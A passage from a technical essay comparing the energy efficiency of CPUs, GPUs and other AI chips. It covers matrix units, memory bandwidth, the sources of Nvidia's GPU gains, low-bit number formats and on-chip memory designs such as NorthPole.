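A shorter companion paper, CSET's *Why AI Chips Matter*, gives an even larger estimate: specialised designs are 10 to 1,000 times more cost-effective than ordinary chips for training, and state-of-the-art transistors add at least another factor of 10. Multiplied together, these give 100 to 10,000. But the factor of 10 comes from newer manufacturing, which would benefit a CPU too, so it doesn't belong in an estimate of how badly suited CPUs are to neural networks.

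A thousandfold gap was a defensible upper estimate in 2020, when Intel's server CPUs had no matrix units. It is of the same order as the 500-fold gap that Hameed and colleagues found for video encoding on processors without SIMD. It was always too high as a typical value, because the best measured average for Google's TPU was 83-fold.

The Alignment Forum post also describes a network that Chen and colleagues trained 3.5 times faster on a 44-core CPU than on Nvidia's V100 GPU. Their software used hashing to predict which few units would be active for each input, and skipped the rest. The CPU did far less arithmetic than the GPU, so the speedup came more from the algorithm than from the processor. The method requires networks in which few units are active at a time, and the post's author doubts that it will displace AI chips.

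### CPUs now have matrix units

Intel has built small matrix multipliers into its server CPUs since the fourth-generation Xeon, code-named Sapphire Rapids. These Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX) add registers that hold two-dimensional blocks of a matrix, called tiles, and an instruction that multiplies two tiles. They work on 8-bit integers and on BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format. *CoX-MoE* (2026) gives the peak BF16 speed of one Sapphire Rapids processor as 18 trillion operations per second with ordinary vector instructions (AVX-512) and 144 trillion with AMX. A high-end workstation GPU, the RTX 6000 Ada, reaches 364 trillion, which is about 20 times the CPU's peak speed without AMX and 2.5 times its peak speed with AMX.

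CPUs run far below these peaks in practice. *DualPace* (2026) cites measurements of 20 trillion operations per second on Sapphire Rapids, a seventh of its peak, and 40 trillion on its successor, Granite Rapids. It also compares a small 12-core Xeon with an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU, on the dense layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. The CPU was up to nearly 100 times slower using AVX-512 instructions and roughly 10 times slower using AMX instructions. The GPU is rated at 450 watts and the CPU at 150, so at rated power the CPU would use about 30 times as much energy as the GPU with AVX-512 and 3 times as much with AMX.

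Arm has a similar feature, the Scalable Matrix Extension (SME). *SMEPilot* (2026) found that SME is not a universal substitute for a CPU's vector units. *SMEPilot* gets its speedups by choosing matrix units, ordinary cores or both for each part of the work. Matrix units help only when there is enough arithmetic to keep them busy.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found the same for AMX in tests of Llama 2 on Intel CPUs. The paper studied secure modes that keep data encrypted, but these slowed inference only slightly, so the results are also informative about ordinary use. In BF16, AMX improved performance by only 1 to 4% at small batch sizes and by hundreds of percent at large ones. On a 60-core processor, adding cores helped up to about 32, after which memory limited performance.

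### Peak arithmetic or memory?

The table shows why by comparing the published specifications of a top Granite Rapids processor with those of Nvidia's B200, a data-centre GPU of the Blackwell generation. The CPU's speed and bandwidth come from *Striking the Right Balance between Compute and Copy* (2025), and the GPU's come from Nvidia.

| | Granite Rapids CPU | B200 GPU | GPU's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
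| Rated power | 500 W | 1,000 W | |
| Peak 8-bit operations per second | 784 trillion | 4,500 trillion | 5.7 times |
| Peak 8-bit operations per joule | 1.6 trillion | 4.5 trillion | 2.9 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 500 GB/s | 8,000 GB/s | 16 times |
| Bytes read from memory per joule | 1 billion | 8 billion | 8 times |

The 2.9-fold gap in peak operations per joule is surprisingly small. Nvidia's older H100 performs 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule (Rahman, *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*), less than twice this CPU's roughly 0.8 trillion in BF16. The gap in memory bandwidth is much wider.

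For a single user of Llama 3.1 8B, memory bandwidth, not arithmetic, limits the speed. In 16-bit numbers the weights take up 16 GB, and the processor must read all of them for each token. At 500 GB/s, it can produce at most 31 tokens per second. Lenovo Press' *Power Efficient LLM Inference with Intel Xeon 6 Processors* (2026) reports almost 30 tokens per second per user on two Granite Rapids processor models at low load. This is closer to the calculated limit than expected, because the servers had two processors and software can sometimes use the memory of both. The arithmetic for 30 tokens per second uses only about 0.1% of the CPU's peak arithmetic speed. By the same calculation from memory bandwidth, the B200 could serve a single user 16 times faster for twice the power.

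Comparing Nvidia's H100 and H200 GPUs comes close to a controlled test of how memory affects performance. The think tank IFP points out that both use the same logic die, but the H200 has more and faster memory and performs better at inference as a result.

There is no such clean test for serving many users at once, but a rough estimate is possible. Lenovo's most efficient configuration, with 96-core processors, produced 8 million tokens per kilowatt-hour while serving 128 users, or 2.2 tokens per joule. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* lists 12,934 tokens per second per GPU for Llama 2 70B in MLPerf, an industry benchmark with fixed models and accuracy targets. Nvidia rates its eight-GPU B200 server at 14.3 kilowatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per GPU, which gives 7.2 tokens per joule. Each of those tokens uses nearly nine times as many weights as a token from the 8B model in Lenovo's test, so the GPU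 system is about 30 times more efficient per weight used.

Some of that factor comes from number formats. Lenovo's CPUs used 16-bit numbers, whereas Blackwell GPUs are built to run 4-bit ones, and MLPerf allows any format that meets the accuracy target. If the GPUs used 4-bit weights, each byte held four times as many weights as on the CPUs. The eightfold gap in bytes per joule would then predict an advantage of 8 × 4 = 32, while the gap in peak arithmetic would predict only about 11. The estimate of 30 is closer to the memory-based prediction, but this agreement is weak evidence because the two tests used different models and probably different prompt lengths.

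CPUs still lose a large share of their throughput when they have to meet response-time limits, much as they did in 2017. In Lenovo Press' *SR650 V4 Scalable Enterprise AI Performance in MLPerf 6.0* (2026), a server with two 86-core Xeons ran Llama 3.1 8B at 776 tokens per second when it could process requests in any order, and at 282 (36%) when requests arrived one by one and it had to respond within time limits. Nvidia's GPUs kept 98% of their throughput on the 70B model.

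### When a CPU is the cheaper choice

GPUs cost more than CPUs, so a lightly used GPU can cost more per token. Chrapek and colleagues calculated the cost of generating a million tokens with Llama 2 7B at Google's cloud prices, with both kinds of chip running in their secure modes. With one request at a time, an H100 cost up to twice as much per token as the CPU. The difference shrank as batches grew and disappeared at a batch size of 128. Longer prompts also favoured the GPU. In batches of four, doubling the prompt length turned the CPU's 86% cost advantage into a 10% disadvantage.

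Software can also reduce how much data a CPU has to read. *SparAMX* (AbouElhamayed, Dotzel and colleagues, 2025) set some of a model's weights to zero and skipped them, which made responses 1.42 times faster. The paper also describes CPUs as consuming less energy than GPUs. CPUs do draw less power, but a chip that draws half the power and takes ten times as long uses five times the energy.

### Claims and their conditions

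The size of the gap depends on which generations of CPU and GPU are compared. In *GDEV-AI*, Palaniappan (2026) tested both a 24-core Granite Rapids with AMX and a four-core Xeon from 2013, because data centres still use such old machines. On the GPU side, *AI Inference*, an Nvidia results page, lists 296 tokens per second for eight H200s and 1,280 for eight B200s on the same MLPerf test, so choosing the newer GPU multiplies the gap by more than four. The next section explains why GPUs have improved so quickly.

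The gap therefore depends on the CPU and AI chip compared, the number format, the batch size and how much the work depends on memory. The evidence suggests that a current server CPU using its matrix units needs roughly 3 to 30 times as much energy as a current GPU for the same work. A thousandfold gap today would require an old CPU or software that doesn't use the CPU's vector and matrix units.

| AI chip's advantage | Comparison | Conditions |
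|---|---|---|
| 15 to 30 times the speed | First TPU and Haswell CPU | Six Google networks, strict response times |
| 17 to 34 times the work per joule | First TPU and Haswell CPU | Host server's power included |
| 41 to 83 times the work per joule | First TPU and Haswell CPU | Host server's power excluded |
| 69 to 196 times the work per joule | Simulated TPU with faster memory and Haswell CPU | Host server's power excluded |
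| 10 to 1,000 times the cost-effectiveness | AI chips and CPUs in 2020 (CSET) | Training, before Intel's server CPUs had matrix units |
| Up to nearly 100 times the speed | RTX 4090 and 12-core Xeon with AVX-512 | Dense layers of an 8B model; GPU rated at three times the power |
| About 10 times the speed | RTX 4090 and the same Xeon with AMX | Same layers and power ratings |
| About 30 times the work per joule | B200 server and 96-core Xeon server | Rough estimate across different models; many users; GPU free to use shorter numbers |
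| 0.5 to 1 times the tokens per dollar | H100 and 60-core Xeon | 7B model, BF16, secure modes, short prompts, batches of 1 to 128 |

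## Where did the GPU gains of the past decade come from?

Nvidia's H100 GPU of 2022 can perform about 1,000 times as many operations per second as the company's K20X of 2012. *IEEE Spectrum* named this trend "Huang's law" after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on Nvidia's blog. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, split the gain into four factors in a conference talk, *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023). The B200 of 2024 raised the gain to about 5,000-fold over twelve years, and Dally extended his account to it in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024) and in a May 2026 lecture in Singapore, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026).

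| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Newer process nodes | 2.5 | 3 |
| Structured sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Two dies in one package | – | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 |

The 12.5 is exactly 1,000 divided by the other three factors, so Dally may have calculated it that way rather than measured it separately. But it agrees with his energy figures, discussed below.

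### What the 5,000 counts

Dally's totals are peak throughput per chip. An operation on 4-bit numbers in 2024 counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers in 2012.

| Chip | Year | Process node | Peak (trillion operations per second) | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 2012 | 28 nm | 3.9 | FP32 baseline |
| P100 | 2016 | 16 nm | 21 | FP16 |
| V100 | 2017 | 16 nm | 125 | Matrix instruction |
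| Quadro RTX 8000 | 2018 | 16 nm | 261 | 8-bit matrix instruction |
| A100 | 2020 | 7 nm | 1,248 | Structured sparsity |
| H100 | 2022 | 5 nm | 4,000 | FP8 |
| B200 | 2024 | 4 nm | 20,000 | FP4, two dies |

The newer chips also draw more power. Nvidia rated the K20X at 235 watts and the H100 at 700, so the thousandfold gain in speed amounts to a gain of about 340-fold in operations per joule. For the B200, Dally gives a 1,250-fold gain in efficiency, which implies four times the K20X's power. This figure already accounts for the B200's second die, which adds power along with throughput. Throughput per die rose 2,500-fold, as Dally points out.

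The peak figures for the last three chips also assume that the network has zeros the chip can skip. The H100 reaches 4,000 trillion operations per second only by skipping half the weights, and performs 2,000 trillion on a network without that pattern of zeros. The B200's figure seems to include the same doubling. The gain is even smaller for a user who needs 16-bit numbers.

| Gain over the K20X | H100 | B200 |
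|---|---|---|
| Peak operations per second | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Peak operations per joule | 340 | 1,250 |
| The same, with no zeros to skip | 170 | 625 |
| The same, in 16-bit numbers | 85 | 155 |

Even the last row assumes that all the chip's arithmetic units are busy. Dally's curve rises tenfold from the V100 to the A100. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, reports that the A100 was only 1.2 to 2.2 times as fast in measured times for six MLPerf networks. Part of the gap comes from number format, since the A100 is only about 2.5 times as fast as the V100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Some of the rest comes from memory bandwidth, which grew more slowly than arithmetic speed. Tuning the software also raises measured speed. According to Dally, Nvidia's engineers made the H100 2.5 to 3 times faster on MLPerf this way in the six months after its release.

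### Why short numbers save so much

Multiplying two numbers by hand means multiplying every digit of one by every digit of the other and adding up the results. A hardware multiplier does the same with bits, so two 4-bit numbers produce 16 one-bit products, two 8-bit numbers produce 64, and two 32-bit numbers produce 1,024. The energy of a multiplication therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. In Horowitz's 45 nm figures, which Dally uses, a 32-bit integer multiplication takes 3.1 pJ and an 8-bit one takes 0.2 pJ. The ratio is 15.5, close to the 16 expected from the square law.

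The energy used by addition and data movement grows in proportion to the number of bits, not its square, because an adder handles each bit position once and a wire uses the same energy for each bit it carries. By Horowitz's figures, a whole MAC uses 4.6 pJ in FP32, 1.5 pJ in FP16 and 0.23 pJ in 8-bit integers. Going from FP32 to 8-bit integers therefore gives a 20-fold saving, fairly close to Dally's 16.

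The next step, to 4 bits, gained less. In his lecture Dally said it was worth almost another factor of four, but that would bring the total to nearly 64, and he gives 32. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that the company's Blackwell chips run FP4 only twice as fast as FP8 in the GB200 version and three times as fast in the GB300, which explains the smaller number.

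One reason is the accumulator, the part of a MAC unit that holds the running sum. It has to be wide enough to hold the sum of thousands of products, however few bits the inputs have. *Learning from Students* (2024), a study of number formats, found that the accumulator took up 13.8% more area than the multiplier in a common 4-bit floating-point format. Once the multiplier is the smaller of the two, shrinking it further can't save much area.

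### How sixteen values can be enough

An FP4 number can only be 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6. To represent real weights, the chip stores a scale factor for each small block of numbers. If the largest weight in a block is 0.9, the scale factor is 0.9 ÷ 6 = 0.15. A weight of 0.31 becomes 0.31 ÷ 0.15 = 2.07, which rounds to 2 and decodes as 0.30. But if the block also contains an outlier of 9, the scale factor rises to 1.5, and the weight of 0.31 becomes 0.21 and rounds to zero.

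Small blocks limit this damage, because an outlier reduces precision only for the numbers in its own block. Nvidia's NVFP4 format gives each block of 16 numbers an 8-bit scale factor, so each number takes 4.5 bits on average. Another method is to clip the rare large values, which causes big errors in those few numbers but allows finer steps for the rest. Dally says the best clipping point makes 4 bits almost as accurate as 6.

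Each bit removed from an integer format doubles the typical rounding error, a loss of 6 decibels (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *INT v.s. FP*). Chen and colleagues found that integers are more accurate than floating-point numbers at 8 bits when the scaling blocks are small, but that floating point is usually more accurate at 4 bits. Because integer units are smaller and use less energy, they argue that the industry's move to floating point has sacrificed some efficiency.

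### What 4 bits cost in accuracy

A trained model can now run with 4-bit weights and lose little accuracy if the conversion is done carefully. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) compared 16-bit, 4-bit and 3-bit versions of reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The table gives average scores on six reasoning benchmarks, and each range covers several conversion methods.

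| Model | 16-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 30 billion weights | 74.8 | 74.1 to 77.3 | 64.4 to 74.7 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 72.5 | 61.2 to 73.2 | 45.7 to 67.1 |

Most of the benchmarks had only 100 questions, so a difference of one or two points means little. The larger model had no measurable loss at 4 bits, and the smaller one had a large loss only with plain rounding.

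But the 4-bit models usually produced longer chains of reasoning, by about 4 to 14% with the better conversion methods and over 40% with plain rounding. The extra length can cancel the time saved. On one benchmark, the 4-billion-weight model took 285 seconds in 16-bit numbers and 292 seconds with 4-bit weights, although the 4-bit version produced each token faster. At 3 bits, the same model's output was nearly four times as long with two of the methods.

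Benchmark scores can also hide the damage from low precision in agents, which work through a task in many steps and call other software. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) reports that 4-bit agents kept their scores on a standard benchmark, but some models made failed tool calls more often. The benchmark allows ten failed calls per task, so the agents had room to recover. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that 4-bit coding agents can reach the same final accuracy by different routes and fail in different ways.

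Training in 4 bits is harder, because small errors in the corrections to the weights can build up over a long run. Nvidia trained a 12-billion-weight model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and compared it with an FP8 version. The 4-bit model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for the FP8 version. On coding it scored 56.7% against 59.5%, and its final loss was slightly more than 1.5% higher.

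Only part of this run used 4-bit numbers. Nvidia kept 16% of the linear layers and the attention calculations in 16-bit numbers, and stored the master copy of the weights in FP32. When the engineers put every linear layer into FP4, training broke down. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best techniques from several groups and narrowed the loss gap to about 1%, but their 8-billion-weight model still failed after 300 billion tokens when they used FP4 throughout. They also warn that short tests can mislead because weaker recipes often look better early in a run.

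### Why 32 to 4 can't happen again

Going from 32 bits to 4 made the numbers eight times shorter, and doing so again would leave half a bit per number. Dally notes that arithmetic coding, a compression method, can store a symbol in less than one bit on average. That would save storage and data movement, but the chip would still have to decode the symbols before computing with them.

Some researchers have gone down to ternary weights, which can only be −1, 0 or 1, so the chip just adds, subtracts or skips each input and the MAC needs no multiplier. *MiniCPM4* (2025) describes a 0.5-billion-weight ternary model that beat a 0.6-billion-weight 16-bit model on knowledge tests. This is encouraging, but both models are tiny. *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026) summarises a comparison of models with up to 8 billion weights, where models at 2 bits or below needed more training tokens to reach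 their best performance. The best recipe spent about 90% of the training budget in full precision before switching, so it saved energy mainly when running the model.

Converting a finished model to 2 bits does much more harm. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues, 2026), a 2-bit version of Qwen3 with 8 billion weights scored 17.2% on 500 mathematics problems. It often failed because it repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. When software detected these loops and used a 16-bit version to help, the score rose to 74.2%.

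Even a perfect 2-bit format would gain less than the earlier steps did. Dally shows that arithmetic takes 47% of the energy in an experimental Nvidia accelerator, and moving data in and out of on-chip memories takes nearly all the rest. If those shares hold at 4 bits, halving the number length would cut the energy for arithmetic to a quarter at best and the energy for data movement to a half, so the chip would use 0.47 ÷ 4 + 0.53 ÷ 2 = 0.38 of its former energy. This gain of 2.6 times is an optimistic estimate, since the accumulator wouldn't shrink that fast.

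Dally also favours logarithmic numbers, which store each value as a power of two with a fractional exponent. Multiplying two of them only requires adding their exponents, and the worst rounding error for a 4-bit format is 9%, compared with 13% for floating point. Adding them is awkward, although a chip can postpone the conversion out of logarithmic form until it has summed thousands of products. Dally concedes that floating point is nearly as good, which is why chipmakers have mostly ignored logarithmic numbers.

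### One instruction, 128 operations

GPUs adopted complex instructions, the remedy that worked for video encoding in the second section. Dally estimates that a GPU built on a 45 nm process uses about 30 pJ to fetch and decode each instruction and read its inputs, even though it doesn't predict branches or reorder instructions. In 2012 each lane of a GPU did one multiply-add per instruction. Nvidia later added an instruction that does four, and in 2017 one that multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions.

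| 16-bit instruction | MACs | Arithmetic (pJ) | Overhead (pJ) | Total per MAC (pJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply-add | 1 | 1.5 | 30 | 31.5 |
| Four-way dot product | 4 | 6 | 30 | 9 |
| 4-by-4 matrix multiply | 64 | 110 | 30 | 2.2 |

The energy per MAC falls 14-fold from the top row to the bottom, close to Dally's 12.5. The V100, the first chip with the matrix instruction, reached six times the P100's peak throughput at the same rated power and on nearly the same manufacturing process. This is good evidence that instruction design matters a great deal.

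Nvidia also has little left to gain from cutting overhead. Dally puts the overhead on current GPUs at about 11%, so removing all of it would improve efficiency by only about a tenth.

### Skipping zeros in a fixed pattern

After engineers set some of a network's weights to zero, they train it a little more so that the remaining weights compensate. Dally's team failed for years before it got hardware to benefit from the zeros. One experimental chip, SCNN, matched up nonzero weights and inputs wherever they fell, but it then had to sort the results and add them into scattered memory locations, which used up much of the saving.

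The method that worked uses the regular pattern from the first section, in which two weights in every group of four are zero. The chip stores only the other two, with a short tag recording their positions, and uses the tag to pick out the matching inputs. It then does an ordinary dense multiplication with half the work. All Nvidia's data-centre GPUs since the A100 can do this, and it accounts for the factor of 2 in Dally's product.

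The gain requires developers to prune the network's weights to fit the pattern, because otherwise the chip has nothing to skip. Dally hopes to go further by allowing fewer nonzero weights per group and by skipping zeros in the inputs. Keeping one weight in four would double peak performance again, but developers would have to remove half of the remaining weights.

### How much of the gain was really process?

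Dally attributes only a threefold gain in performance per watt to manufacturing improvements between the 28 nm and 4 nm nodes. He adds that the spacing of the metal wires shrank by slightly less than a factor of three, despite the sevenfold difference in the node names. Performance per watt is a reasonable measure of gains in energy per operation.

Dally's breakdown understates how much denser circuitry raised throughput per chip. If wires are nearly three times closer together in both directions, up to nine times as much circuitry fits in the same area. The K20X had 7.1 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion. A matrix instruction that does 64 MACs is useful only if the chip has room for 64 multipliers in every unit that executes it, so part of the gain Dally lists under complex instructions needed those extra transistors. Nvidia rates the H100 at 67 trillion ordinary FP32 operations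 per second outside its matrix units, which is 17 times the K20X's speed without short numbers, matrix instructions or sparsity.

Google's first TPU helps separate the two effects, because Google made it on the same 28 nm generation as the K20X. At its measured power, it performed 2.3 trillion 8-bit operations per joule. The H100, made several process generations later, performs 2.9 trillion per joule at its rated power. The comparison favours the TPU, which handled only integers and had a hundredth of the H100's memory bandwidth. Still, it suggests that most of the energy saving from short numbers and shared instructions was available without better transistors. The H100's extra transistors gave it 22 times the TPU's throughput on one chip.

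Newer nodes also improve real workloads less than peak performance. *Defying Moore* models the effect of moving a chip from 12 nm to 3 nm without changing its design. Arithmetic density rises 6.7-fold, but language models run at most 2.9 times faster, because part of their running time depends on memory bandwidth, which a finer process doesn't improve.

### The accelerator wall

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) argued in *The Accelerator Wall* that if transistors stop improving, designers mostly can't keep finding gains elsewhere. There are only so many ways to arrange a fixed computation on a fixed number of transistors, so once designers have found a near-optimal arrangement, a specialised chip gets better only when its transistors do. In a post on the blog Computer Architecture Today, they call the gains from optimisation "non-recurring".

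Fuchs and Wentzlaff used the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to estimate how fast a chip should be, given its process node, size, clock speed and power. They divided each chip's actual improvement by the improvement its physical properties predicted. This ratio, which they call the chip specialisation return, measures how much the design itself improved.

GPUs drawing video games improved 13- to 16-fold between the 65 nm and 16 nm generations, mostly because of better transistors. Better design contributed a factor of only 1.0 to 1.6. Chips that mine Bitcoin became 510 times faster per unit of area in under four years, with a factor of 307 from better transistors and 1.7 from better design. Bitcoin miners got their one big gain from specialisation when they switched from general-purpose chips to dedicated ones.

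For neural networks, by contrast, the return from specialisation was still growing quickly. On FPGAs, chips whose circuits the customer can rewire, it improved by up to six times within a few years for two image-recognition networks. Fuchs and Wentzlaff attributed this to the field being young and expected the gains to level off. They projected that such chips could still become 2.7 to 3.5 times more efficient by the 5 nm manufacturing node, which they assumed would be the last.

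The GPUs Nvidia has released since then allow a rough version of the same test. Peak throughput rose 77-fold from the Quadro RTX 8000 of 2018 to the B200, while the number of transistors rose 11-fold, from 18.6 billion to 208 billion. Throughput per transistor therefore rose about sevenfold. Using 4-bit instead of 8-bit numbers explains a factor of 2, and sparsity explains another 2. The remaining factor is about 1.7, the same as for the Bitcoin miners. The exact match is luck, because the calculation ignores clock speed and the many transistors used for memory, but the size of the remainder fits the accelerator wall well.

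The argument applies only to a fixed computation, and the factor of 4 from formats and sparsity came from AI developers changing theirs to suit the hardware. Bitcoin miners can't choose a simpler hash function, but a developer can train a network that works with 4-bit weights. Developers can get around the wall this way only as long as networks tolerate further simplification, and the results at 3 bits and below suggest that the limit is not far off.

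*Defying Moore* is more optimistic about the gains from better design. It reports that Galileo, a simulated 12 nm chip, outperforms Nvidia's 7 nm A100 and 5 nm H100 on neural networks. If that's right, better designs could still use transistors more efficiently than GPUs do. However, nobody has built Galileo, and chips tend to perform better in simulation than in practice.

### Dally's estimate of what is left

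In 2024 Dally expected better sparsity, number formats and data movement to make hardware about ten times more efficient, and more efficient and specialised models to add a further 10 to 100 times. He gave no derivation for either figure, and Nvidia has an interest in optimistic forecasts. In 2026 he said in Singapore that the easy steps were over and that whatever follows FP4 would be harder, though he still saw room for "a bunch of doublings".

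A small 5 nm test chip from his research group gives some support for the hardware estimate. It performs 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule when half its inputs are zero, about five times the B200's peak of roughly 20 trillion. But it reaches this efficiency only at its lowest voltage, where its clock runs at less than a tenth of its top speed. A GPU run this way would need more than ten times as many arithmetic units to keep its throughput, and it would also have to power external memory and links to other chips, which the test chip lacks.

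By Dally's own figure, efficiency doubled about ten times from the K20X to the B200, whereas a factor of ten is a little over three doublings.

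## How much can be saved by moving data less?

Part of the tenfold gain that Dally expects from better hardware would have to come from moving less data, because 4-bit arithmetic already uses very little energy. Computer Weekly reports that at Nvidia's GTC conference in 2026 he put a 4-bit multiply-add at about 10 femtojoules (0.01 picojoules). Fetching its data from external memory takes about 1,000 times as much energy. Keeping the data close to the arithmetic circuits would reduce this, but memory that close holds far less than external memory.

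### The energy of one bit

Published values for the energy HBM uses to move data differ by about a factor of two. *RPU* (2026), a design study for an inference chip, uses 3.44 picojoules per bit (pJ/bit) for HBM3E, the generation in Blackwell GPUs. *LLMET* (2026), a simulation study, uses 5.74 pJ/bit. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026) tested chips of an older generation and modelled the newest one, HBM4, at 6.2 to 6.7 pJ/bit. Ma and Patterson list an HBM4 stack at 40 watts for 1,638 GB/s, which works out to 3.1 pJ/bit. The calculations below use 5 pJ/bit.

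The table also shows ordinary DRAM, calculated from Ma and Patterson's approximate figures, and on-chip memory, from Jouppi and colleagues' 7 nm energy figures.

| Memory | Energy per bit (pJ) | Energy to read 70 GB (J) |
|---|---|---|
| DDR5 module (servers) | 29 | 16 |
| LPDDR5 module (phones) | 7.4 | 4.1 |
| HBM | 3.1 to 6.7 | 1.7 to 3.8 |
| 1 MB on-chip memory | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 8 KB on-chip memory | 0.12 | 0.07 |

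Most of the energy in the HBM row goes to moving data. *RPU* gives 0.18 pJ per bit for reading the data, which means activating a row of memory cells, and 0.25 pJ for the connection to the processor. Nearly all the rest goes to wires across the memory dies, at 0.2 pJ per millimetre, and vertical links through the stack, at about 0.15 pJ per layer.

The on-chip rows cover only the read, so they apply when the memory is right beside the arithmetic. Moving a bit 25 millimetres across a large chip at 0.2 pJ per millimetre would use as much energy as reading it from HBM. Wires on a processor may use somewhat less energy than those in a memory stack, but a big central memory would still lose much of the saving.

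### One token from a 70-billion-weight model

Chip designers commonly estimate the energy per token, as *Any-Rate* (2026) does, by multiplying the number of bits read from external memory by the energy per bit, then adding the energy of the computation. A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights reads each weight once per token when it serves one user. That is 560 billion bits, which take 2.8 J to read at 5 pJ per bit.

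The arithmetic takes about 1/160 as much energy as reading the weights. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) reports 0.246 pJ per multiply-accumulate, including the running sum and rounding, for a simulated 8-bit floating-point circuit at 5 nm. Seventy billion of these operations take 0.017 J.

Batching spreads the energy of reading the weights over many users. With 64 requests in a batch, each token's share falls to 0.04 J. But batching doesn't reduce the energy needed to read each user's key-value cache. Reading the 43 GB cache of a 128,000-token conversation takes 1.7 J for every new token. Patel and Singh put the cache of a 4,000-token conversation at 1.3 GB, which takes 0.05 J to read.

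| Requests in the batch | Weights, per token (J) | Weights and cache, 4,000 tokens of context (J) | Weights and cache, 128,000 tokens of context (J) | Shortest wait per token, 4,000 tokens of context (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.80 | 2.85 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 2.1 | 10 |
| 64 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 1.8 | 19 |

The last column assumes the B200's 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth and counts only the time for the reads. With short contexts, batching 64 requests cuts the energy by a factor of nearly 30 but doubles the wait. The energy saving falls to a factor of 2.6 with long contexts. Model designers have also made the cache smaller. The 70B model above shares each set of stored keys and values among several attention heads, and DeepSeek's models compress them further, which Patel and Singh say makes the cache roughly ten times smaller than in the original design.

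Manohararajah and Thangarasa measured the same trade-off on Nvidia's B300 GPU, running a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with a 16,000-token context. With one user, each token took 994 millijoules (mJ) and arrived after 2.15 ms. With 16 users, each token took 347 mJ and arrived after 6.35 ms, so energy multiplied by waiting time was almost the same. Each extra user added 0.28 ms, close to the 0.23 ms the GPU needs to read one user's cache at full bandwidth, which is good evidence that reading the cache causes the added delay.

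Their measurements also show that memory reads account for only part of the energy. Generating one token for a single user means reading 3.9 GB, which at 5 pJ per bit takes about 0.16 J of the 0.99 J. Manohararajah and Thangarasa attribute most of the remainder to a fixed delay of about 1.6 ms per step, which they think comes from the software and programmable hardware between the model and the arithmetic. They inferred this cause from the timings without profiling the software, and their start-up, Exstill, is designing a rival chip. Still, the delay itself is real, and it matters most for small models, whose weights take little time to read.

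Better memory saves less energy when a server runs large batches with short contexts. The earlier estimate of 7.2 tokens per joule for a B200 server running a 70B model is equivalent to 0.14 J per token. Reading the weights would use about a third of that if 64 users shared each read, and less if the server used larger batches or 4-bit weights, as it probably did. The savings are large when users want fast answers or have long contexts.

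### Filling the chip with memory

Groq, a chip start-up, and Cerebras, which makes processors the size of a whole silicon wafer, both tried to hold entire models in on-chip memory. By the figures above, reading our 70 GB of weights for a single user would take 0.12 J from on-chip memory, against 2.8 J from HBM, and the user wouldn't have to wait for a batch. But on-chip capacity is limited. Ma and Patterson write that language models soon outgrew these chips, and that both companies later had to add external DRAM.

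Nvidia has since adopted the approach. In March 2026 it unveiled a system built on Groq's technology, according to Outlook Business' *AMD To Acquire Chip Startup Taalas To Boost AI Inference Capabilities*. Each chip in this system, the Groq 3 LPX, has 500 MB of on-chip memory, so a rack of 256 chips has 128 GB. Manohararajah and Thangarasa calculate that Gemma 4 31B, which has 31 billion weights, needs at least 64 chips, and that the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B needs about 50 if the chips also hold the caches of twelve users with 16,000 tokens each.

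Nvidia describes two ways to use the rack. The Groq chips can run the feedforward part of each layer, which needs the weights but not the cache, while GPUs handle attention over the context. Alternatively, the Groq chips can run a small model that guesses the next few tokens, and a large model on the GPUs then checks these guesses in a single pass (speculative decoding). In both cases, the large model's cache stays in HBM.

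### NorthPole

IBM's NorthPole is the best-documented test of how much energy on-chip memory saves on language models. It is a near-memory chip, a digital design that keeps its weights in memory beside the arithmetic units. It has 22 billion transistors and is made on a 12 nm process. Each of its 256 cores has 0.75 MB of memory next to a matrix unit that performs 4,096 4-bit operations per clock cycle. Together the cores hold 192 MB and read it at 13 TB/s, well above the B200's external bandwidth. Another 32 MB buffers data entering and leaving the chip.

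IBM's researchers took inspiration for NorthPole from the brain, where memory and computation also sit together. But NorthPole does ordinary arithmetic and doesn't use spikes, so its results are evidence about near-memory design and only weak evidence about spiking hardware.

*Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues, 2024) describes running a model with 3 billion weights on 16 of these chips, each on its own card in one server. Fourteen cards each held one layer and its cache, and the last two shared the output layer. A token's intermediate results passed from card to card. The server handled 28 users, two per layer, so the cards could work on different pairs at the same time. The weights and caches never left the chips, and the results passed between cards were small enough for an ordinary server connection.

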